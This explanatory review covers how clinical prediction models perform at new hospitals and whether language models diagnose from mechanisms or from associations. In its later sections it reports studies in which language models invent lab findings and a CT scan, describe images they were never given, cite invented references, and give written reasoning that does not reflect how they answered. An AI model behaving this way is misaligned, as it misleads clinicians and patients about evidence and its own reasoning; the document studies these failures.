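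Training on data from more hospitals may reduce the problem without any special method. Other researchers who looked for differences between regions within eICU found that ordinary models already transferred well. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that, with 208 hospitals, at least one in the training data nearly always resembles the new one. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018), Johnson, Pollard and Naumann used the same database and also found that a single model trained across many hospitals worked well at hospitals it had not seen, even compared with a model retrained on each hospital's own data. They also found that testing on many hospitals left out of training gives a reasonable estimate of performance at new ones.

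*Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* (2025) used 1.6 million children's emergency visits at five American health systems to train models that predict sepsis from the first four hours of care. On 719,298 later visits, the AUROC was 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.94 for a model made of many decision trees. The training visits ended in February 2020 and the test visits began in January 2021, so the models still performed well after the pandemic began. But the test visits came from the same five health systems, so the results don't show how well the models would work at other hospitals.

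Most warnings could still be wrong despite the high AUROC. Depending on the threshold, a positive result from the tree model multiplied the odds of sepsis by 4.67 to 6.18, not much more than a fever multiplies the odds of the disease in the invented hospital. If 1 in 1,000 children at an emergency department were about to develop sepsis, a positive result would raise a child's risk from 0.1% to at most 0.6%.

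### Adapting a pretrained model

Hospitals with too little data to build a good model might start from one built elsewhere. Developers train a foundation model to learn general patterns from a very large collection of unlabeled records, then adapt it to particular tasks. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (2024), Guo, Fries and colleagues tested one trained to predict the next entry in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They tested it at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and on the Boston data in MIMIC-IV.

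The foundation model turns each patient's history into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict the outcome. The researchers trained the regression on local patients, so even the "off-the-shelf" version was partly local. In another version, they also continued the foundation model's general training on local records. They averaged the results over eight tasks, including death in hospital, readmission and five abnormal blood results. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, in percentage points.

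| | AUROC, Toronto | Calibration error, Toronto | AUROC, Boston | Calibration error, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model trained locally | 0.855 | 1.5 | 0.807 | 1.6 |
| Stanford model with a local last step | 0.880 | 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.7 |
| Stanford model with further local training | 0.901 | 0.6 | 0.848 | 0.5 |

The difference in AUROC between the conventional model and the off-the-shelf version could be due to chance, but the other improvements over the conventional model were statistically significant. At both hospitals, however, the conventional local model was still the best at predicting a long stay.

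After further local training, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled patients to match a conventional model trained on all the labelled patients. But a hospital would need data from many more than 128 patients. The further training used many unlabelled local records, and the researchers chose the model's settings with a separate set of labelled patients, which they kept at full size. Half of the 128 patients should also have the condition, which may be rare. Severe sodium deficiency, for example, occurred in 92 of 37,960 admissions in Toronto, so finding 64 cases would take about 26,000 admissions.

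A foundation model can use only the entries that match its vocabulary of codes. In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) used the Stanford model at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. They could translate 98% of the diagnosis codes into the model's vocabulary, but only 69% of laboratory measurements and 36% of drugs. They then trained a final step on local patients to predict the length of each of 81,371 admissions.

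Overall, the predictions explained 70% of the variation in length of stay on a logarithmic scale. But they explained only 33% within rehabilitation wards and 16% within cancer wards, where simple counts of each patient's codes did slightly better (36% and 17%). Much of the overall result may therefore come from differences between types of ward, such as the median stay of 2 days in surgery and 22 days in rehabilitation. Predicting length of stay is also a different task from recognising a disease.

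### The same blood result, different codes

The abnormal blood results that Guo and colleagues used as labels mean much the same at any hospital, because a threshold such as 7 mmol/L of potassium is the same in Toronto and Boston. Diagnosis codes are much less consistent. Between 2018 and 2022, the Toronto hospital and Stanford's children's hospital treated patients of similar ages with broadly similar laboratory results, but in a comparison of seven conditions, Stanford's staff recorded the diagnosis code for each one more often. The odds that an admission had the relevant code were 2.2 times as high at Stanford for a shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and 18.4 times as high for high potassium.

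Codes also missed most cases. Across the two children's hospitals and Stanford's adult patients, only about 20% of admissions with an abnormal result had the matching code, though few patients without an abnormal result had the code. Toronto and Stanford also used different normal ranges for potassium and platelets, so the same platelet count could be normal at one hospital and abnormal at the other. Toronto ordered fewer tests per day, which gave its staff fewer chances to find a problem.

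If staff at the invented hospital coded only half of the patients with the disease, whether or not they had a fever, the effect would be the same as when the hospital counted only severe cases. A model trained on the codes would give a patient with a fever a 15% probability of having the disease instead of 31%. At another hospital with identical patients, where staff coded every case, the model would predict only half as many cases as were recorded.

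Recalibrating the model would help at that second hospital, because the codes there are complete. But if a correctly calibrated model were moved to a hospital that coded only half of its cases, recalibration would replace its correct 31% with 15%. The new predictions would match the patients' actual health less well, but an external validation that used the codes as the correct answers would show an improvement, because the predictions would match the codes better.

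The ranking can also suffer if coding depends on something other than the disease. At Stanford's children's hospital, wards with more abnormal results also tended to have more of the matching codes, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.87. In Toronto the correlations were only 0.01 to 0.36, so codes there probably depended more on how staff on each ward used them. A model trained on such codes could learn which wards record a condition, which would be useless at other hospitals.

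### A cancer model that passed its test

A model can also transfer well without having found anything specific to the disease. The review *Cancer Informatics* describes a model by Placido and colleagues that predicts pancreatic cancer from patterns in people's earlier diagnosis codes. Its developers used the records of 6 million people in Denmark, of whom 24,000 had the cancer, and 3 million American veterans, of whom 3,900 did.

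Reincke and Aghaeepour, in *Mitigation of outcome conflation in predicting patient outcomes using electronic health records*, tested a leading record-based model on 2.3 million patients whose data had not been used to build it. The model could predict pancreatic cancer in these patients, but its scores were also correlated with ovarian cancer. The researchers suspect that confounders caused this correlation, and they confirmed in a simulation that confounders can make a model for one disease less specific.

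Age could have this effect. Suppose 20,000 of 100,000 people are old, and each of two unrelated cancers will affect 100 people, 80 of them old. Half of the old people and 5% of the young have a code for cataracts, which neither cause nor result from either cancer. About 41 of the 100 people with each cancer would have the code, compared with 14% of everyone else. A model trained to predict one of the cancers from this code would have an AUROC of 0.64. It would have the same AUROC for the other cancer, and at any hospital where age, cataracts and cancer were related in the same way.

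External validation would miss the problem in this example because the confounder is the same everywhere. For the same reason, it could miss an X-ray model's use of sex to predict covid-19. Testing the scores against other diseases, as Reincke and Aghaeepour did, can reveal such a shortcut.

Whether the lack of specificity matters depends on how doctors follow up a high score. A model that also detected ovarian cancer might be welcome if people with high scores received a general examination. But if they received only a pancreas scan, a clear result could falsely reassure a woman whose ovarian cancer had raised her score.

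To address this, the researchers trained one model to predict several cancers at once. It distinguished the cancers better than the single-cancer model did, without losing performance. One likely reason is that a model for pancreatic cancer alone treats women with ovarian cancer as a tiny part of a huge group without the disease, so confusing the two barely increases its training error. A model with a separate output for each cancer is trained to tell them apart, though it cannot do so if its inputs lack the information. In the example with cataracts, it would give a person with the code a 0.3% risk of each cancer, which would at least show a doctor that the pattern did not point to one of them.

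### Age, sex, ethnicity and country

Patients' age made a difference when Guo and colleagues moved foundation models between hospitals. A model trained only on children in Toronto averaged an AUROC of about 0.78 on Boston adults, compared with 0.83 for a Stanford model trained on both adults and children. Further training on Boston records raised the Toronto model's AUROC to about 0.82. The Stanford model was also trained on more patients, so age may not explain the whole gap.

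The paediatric sepsis models performed similarly across the demographic groups their developers compared, except those defined by insurance. The AUROC was higher for children on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, than for children with commercial insurance.

Developers can check for differences between ethnic groups only where hospitals record ethnicity. The two American intensive care databases include patients' race, but the two European ones do not. The Toronto hospital does not routinely collect it either.

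Evidence from poorer countries is scarcer still. All four databases come from the United States and western Europe, and Rockenschaub and colleagues do not know whether their findings apply elsewhere. Even the standard scores that intensive care units use to estimate the risk of death have not been validated in many populations, although they are much older and simpler than neural networks. Hayfron-Benjamin, Quartey-Papafio and colleagues (2026) say this is true of West Africans in *Validation of intensive care unit predictive scoring systems in West Africans*, and use patient records from two large hospitals in Ghana to test the scores.

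### One supplier's models at many hospitals

Epic's models offer a rare chance to compare the same finished product in many places. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 studies of 2.3 million patients. Besides the sepsis model, they covered four tools with more than one study:

| What the model predicts | Patients | Combined AUROC | Lowest and highest result | AUROC reported by Epic |
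|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 542,983 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Unplanned readmission | 145,595 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 217,885 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 93,863 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

For every tool, at least 93% of the variation between results was due to something other than chance. The combined figures are therefore a poor guide to how well a tool will work at any one hospital. They may also be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. Most of the studies did not report calibration, so the review could not assess it.

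An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the studies mostly covered first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt some of the current ones to their own patients (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*).

### Where models succeed and fail

A hospital's distance from where a model was developed does not reliably predict how well the model will work there. The deterioration model's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in one study at Yale New Haven. The readmission model scored 0.69 in Lucerne, Switzerland, almost the same as its combined result of 0.70. Sepsis Watch, another sepsis model, scored between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites of an American community health system that had not built it.

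Models often do worse in a narrow group of patients than in patients in general. The readmission model scored 0.72 to 0.76 among all inpatients at three Duke hospitals, but 0.51, no better than guessing, among 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. At the University of Michigan, however, the deterioration model scored 0.80 both for patients with covid-19 and for the rest.

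Thresholds can also fail to transfer, as with the sepsis model. With a threshold of 45, the end-of-life model identified 23% of deaths among older adults in the southeastern United States and wrongly flagged 2% of survivors. With the same threshold, it identified 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford and wrongly flagged 30% of survivors. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital choose its own threshold after a silent test.

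The better results in these studies tended to come from models trained on data from many hospitals, labels based on measurements, and final adjustments with local data. Large drops in performance were more common when a model trained on data from a single source was used where the patients, the definition of the disease and the testing habits were different. These differences usually occurred together, and Butler and colleagues consider such combined shifts the norm in healthcare. In Berlin, for example, the patients, the label for sepsis and probably the pattern of testing all differed from Boston's, so nobody can tell which difference reduced performance the most.

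Local adjustment has the clearest support, because researchers compared the same models before and after it. But it requires data and expertise that many hospitals lack. Epic recommends using data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to adapt the second version of its sepsis model. At the health systems where Wong and colleagues tested that version, this many visits would include roughly 800 to 2,500 cases of sepsis. A small hospital could need years to record that many visits, and its patients, tests and coding rules might change again in the meantime.

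## Do language models diagnose from mechanisms or from associations?

Language models probably use both mechanisms and associations, and existing tests cannot clearly distinguish the two. Unlike patient records, the text they learn from explains how diseases cause symptoms, and the best systems now solve difficult published cases far more often than general doctors do. But language models can find the right answer from cues that have nothing to do with the patient, and their written reasoning is weak evidence of how they reached a diagnosis.

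### What text adds to records

Developers train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text that can include textbooks, research papers and case reports. Sim and Chen (2025) explain in *Critique of impure reason* that reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, get extra training in writing out intermediate steps before they answer.

The invented hospital's table fits either direction of causation. But a textbook can give the direction in one sentence, by stating that the disease causes the fever and that paracetamol lowers the temperature without treating the disease. A model that has learned to continue such sentences could correctly answer that removing everyone's fever would leave all 100 patients ill.

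However, the model learns a mechanism as a pattern of words, and it learns false claims the same way. A model trained on all the studies of acid-reducing drugs and stomach cancer might answer either that the drugs cause the cancer or that they do not.

Textbooks also tend to start with a disease and list its effects, while a doctor starts with the effects and has to infer the disease. *DiagLoop* (2026) hypothesizes that a language model is much more reliable at constructing a case from a known disease than at inferring the disease from a case. This would be another example of a mechanism that is easier to follow from cause to effect than from effect to cause.

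### A model trained only on diagnosis codes

The same kind of network can learn from coded records instead of text. Without textbook knowledge, it learns from the order in which each person's diagnoses entered the record. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, Delphi-2M, trained on the histories of 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Each history lists the age at which a person first received any of 1,256 diagnoses, along with sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. From a history up to a given age, the model calculates which diagnosis is likely to come next and how soon.

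The model's average AUROC among volunteers kept out of training was about 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. When the researchers ran the model unchanged on 1.9 million people in Denmark, it reached 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a test on later British records. A single blood marker predicted diabetes better than the model did.

Doctors can record an effect before its cause. In one person, a series of digestive diagnoses raised the model's predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors diagnosed the cancer. Some of those earlier diagnoses may have been effects of the tumour, like heartburn that leads to a prescription for esomeprazole. In the model, one disease's influence on another was also often about as strong as the reverse. This would be expected if the model has learned which diagnoses occur together, just as the weight of 2.77 between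 fever and disease is the same in both directions.

Delphi-2M's predictions also reflect how the UK Biobank collected its data. Hospital records were missing for some participants, and 93% of septicaemia diagnoses came from hospitals. The model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital record as in people who had none. People who go to hospital are sicker, which may explain part of the difference, but the researchers think some such associations are artefacts. They "caution against interpreting these as causal relationships" that could be used to change a person's future health.

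### Published cases and emergency records

Researchers compare language models with doctors on difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine publishes with their final diagnoses. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays five doctors who rank the most likely diagnoses, choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, watch costs and check the work. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, the system diagnosed about 83% of 304 cases correctly, compared with about 36% for doctors who were free to look things up. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the tests the system chose also had a lower estimated cost.

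All of this took place in a simulation. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the doctors as general physicians, but patients with cases this difficult would often see a specialist.

Dr. CaBot, a research system built on OpenAI's o3, is designed to use similar cases. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses* explains that the system has a library of 7,102 case discussions from the same journal, going back to 1923. For each new patient, it retrieves the two most similar cases, searches the abstracts of medical papers, and then writes a diagnosis with its reasons. It ranked the correct disease first in 60% of cases, compared with 24% for a group of 20 internists.

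A language model's training data may include published cases. Private hospital records mostly avoid this problem. Brodeur and colleagues (2026, summarised by epocrates) tested o1 on 76 emergency patients. The model had only the records available to the doctors at the time, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). At triage, when staff first assess how urgent a case is, it gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42 and 38 for two experienced physicians. eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* adds that the researchers had not cleaned up the records and that the model's lead was smaller at later stages.

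The doctors who judged the answers did not know which ones came from the model. But chance could explain much of the nine-patient gap. The records also contained what staff had chosen to write down, so the model's input already reflected some of their judgement.

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. The models consistently did worst at listing the possible diagnoses early on and better at giving the final one. They could still have a large lead over doctors at triage if doctors also find that stage hard.

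### Trials with doctors and patients

Access to a good model does not always improve doctors' diagnoses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of GPT-4, now an old model, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A physician's essay on the Harvard Medical School website describes a follow-up study in which doctors did improve. Some read the model's opinion before they started, and others gave the model their own diagnosis and asked for a second opinion. In the second group, the model often stayed close to the doctor's diagnosis despite instructions to ignore it. Such a second opinion adds little because it partly repeats the doctor's own judgment, as does a risk score that depends on which tests the doctor ordered.

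*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial with real patients in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. About half of the 103 clinical officers who treated them had help from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with this help and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the model may have made no difference. Independent reviewers found no sign that the model harmed anyone. The trial measured failed treatment, not wrong diagnoses, and treatment can succeed even when the diagnosis is wrong.

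### Other languages and untidy stories

Language models do well on written exams in several languages. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correctly answered between 95.6% and 97.2% of 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Local knowledge can still matter. In *From knowledge to judgment*, an analysis of the Chinese nursing exam, international models had a cultural or linguistic error rate of 15.8%, compared with 3.2% for Chinese models, though both groups had similar difficulty with clinical reasoning.

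Exam questions are much tidier than patients' own accounts. The physician who wrote the Harvard Medical School essay gave Dr. CaBot an unorganised account of a man whose large intestine had twisted. The system invented laboratory values, examination findings and a CT scan, and diagnosed a twisted stomach. When the physician instead entered the formal summary written by the man's doctors, the system apparently invented nothing. It diagnosed an obstruction of the small intestine, which was slightly wrong but would have led to the same operation. Those doctors had already done part of the diagnostic work by deciding which findings mattered.

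### Taking away the right answer

A model that works out its answer from mechanisms should reject all the options when none is right. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 68 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. Accuracy fell least for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (from 93% to 84%) and o3-mini (from 96% to 79%). The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%.

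Newer models still fail, though less often. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested four of them on 300 MedQA questions, once without the correct option and once without the patient description. Each version included an option for "the answer is not listed" or "there is not enough information". The instructions hinted that this option might be right, which probably made the test easier.

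| Model | Chose a wrong answer when the correct one was missing | Chose an answer when the patient's description was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 13% |

The models answered 100 of these questions in their original form and got 92% to 96% right, so they would have got some wrong anyway. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) avoided this problem by counting only questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19% of the time. These were mathematics questions, so the failure is not specific to medicine. None of these studies tested the stronger models released since.

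Some of the failures seem to reflect how models take exams rather than what they know about disease. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from difficult cases in the medical journal JAMA. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. When "I don't know" replaced that option, the model chose it only 25% of the time, although the cases and the wrong answers were the same. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports similar patterns in people and language models, so a failure on this test doesn't rule out causal knowledge.

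The models also ranked differently when they had no options to choose from. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message from 50 conversations about health, and used language models from other companies to judge the replies. Claude Opus 4.8 had chosen the most wrong options in the exam questions but gave an overconfident reply in only 8% of conversations, while Gemini 3.5 Flash had chosen the fewest and did so in 33%. The true rates may be higher, because in a sample of 50 replies the judges accepted 66% to 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians accepted 52%.

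### Taking away the image

Models can also answer some questions about images they have not been given. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66% correctly with the images and 38% without them, while guessing would give 20%.

The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 20%, so the original wrong options evidently helped the model guess. With the images, accuracy rose to 91%, probably because irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

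Later models had the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used question sets, three of them medical. On average, four models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described images they hadn't been given. The researchers also trained a small language model on only the text of chest X-ray questions, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. If a question's wording gives away the answer, a high score is poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

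### Changing or adding one detail

A more direct test of causal reasoning is to change one finding so that a different disease explains the case better. Gu and colleagues did this for 40 questions by replacing the image with one that matched an option that had been wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%, though some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

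Researchers have also built written versions of this test. In an example from *MedEinst* (2026), the symptoms stay the same but the patient's history changes from a collapsed lung to a clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lungs. *MamaBench* (2026) contains similar pairs of cases about mothers and children. It defines "diagnostic fixation" as getting the first case right and then wrongly giving the same diagnosis for the second.

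*METER* (2026) explicitly tests reasoning about cause and effect. One passage describes how a procedure opens a blocked artery and restores blood flow. The model must then work out what would have happened if one of the known conditions had been reversed. A correct answer shows that the model can use a causal statement it has just been given, but not that it would recall one when making a diagnosis.

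Adding an irrelevant detail often changes a model's answer, though it should not. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) added to each MedQA question a sentence that pointed towards a particular wrong answer. When they prevented a model from using that sentence, it gave the right answer again. By the model's internal numbers, the added sentence was also the one that fitted the case least well, even when the model's answer followed it. The model therefore had the information it needed to reject the sentence, but that information did not determine its answer. A correction based on this finding raised the accuracy of three models by 17 to 23 points, but lowered it by about 2 points on questions without the added sentence.

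*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used similar distractions and physiologically impossible details, and found that every model it tested lacked robustness.

### What a written explanation shows

A language model produces both its diagnosis and its explanation by predicting words. A doctor can check whether the explanation is medically sound, but this does not show whether the model used it to reach the diagnosis. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a plan for a study that will rate written reasoning, makes the same distinction.

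Correct answers can come with wrong reasons. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) asked four fairly small open models to explain their verdict on every option in questions from Spain's exam for medical specialists. In between 13% (Gemma-3-27B) and 38% (Qwen3-8B) of their correct answers, the models rejected another option for a wrong reason. They were no less confident in these answers than in those with sound reasons. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5's reasoning on an orthopaedic exam was usually good when its answer was correct, but that a third of its references were invented or misrepresented.

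An explanation can also describe evidence the model never saw. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images, the models' reasoning looked no different from when they had real images. The models described features that would support the chosen answer and often did not mention the text cues that may have led them to it.

Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer. In the Spanish exam, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 77% to 62% when it had to give a reason for each option. Guo, Yan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 13 points lower on the JAMA cases when it wrote out its reasoning first. These explanations may therefore be a poor guide to what the model does when it answers directly.

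Explanations are still useful as arguments that a doctor can check. At a public demonstration, Dr. CaBot and an expert physician both diagnosed Löfgren syndrome, a rare form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis. The physician started from a group of four symptoms, while Dr. CaBot emphasised that small nodules in the lungs followed the lymph vessels. A doctor could look for those nodules on the scan, whether or not they had led the system to its diagnosis.

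Another way to test an explanation is to ask the model what would have to change for a different diagnosis to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats this as a separate ability, because a model may justify its diagnosis well but fail to identify a realistic change that would overturn it.

### Causal knowledge or familiar cases?

The best evidence for simple matching is that GPT-5's accuracy fell to the level of guessing when it had neither the image nor the original wrong options. It must have been relying on links between questions and answers, or on memory of the questions themselves. But this shows how the model answers when the evidence is missing, and it did much better with the images.

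Memory of particular questions cannot fully explain the models' success. The emergency records in Brodeur and colleagues' study were not published cases. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models did about equally well on published questions and on new ones written by experts. However, a new question can still resemble many old ones. Different models also made identical mistakes on the hardest questions, which suggests they had learned some of the same associations. The errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayes's rule or concerned changing scientific knowledge.

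One of the MAI-DxO cases looks more like reasoning from causes. 字母榜 describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy. The five roles add no medical facts, so the system's advantage may have come from searching for findings that the leading diagnosis left unexplained. Ranking diseases by the symptoms they explain has a similar aim. But textbooks describe bleeding gums and a lack of fruit together in scurvy, so the system could have reached the diagnosis by association alone.

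Doctors also rely on recognition in routine cases and turn to mechanisms mainly in difficult ones. Whether a model uses mechanisms or associations therefore matters most for combinations of findings that rarely appear in print, such as high potassium in the woman who had diarrhoea and took enalapril. Her urine test showed a potassium gradient of 10.1, which pointed to the diarrhoea, whereas a gradient of 3 would have pointed to enalapril.

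If a model gave diarrhoea as the cause in both versions, it would not be using the mechanism. But a changed answer wouldn't prove that it was, because the model might only have learned that a low gradient often goes with drugs like enalapril. Researchers could make that explanation less likely by changing several findings at once, in combinations that textbooks don't describe.
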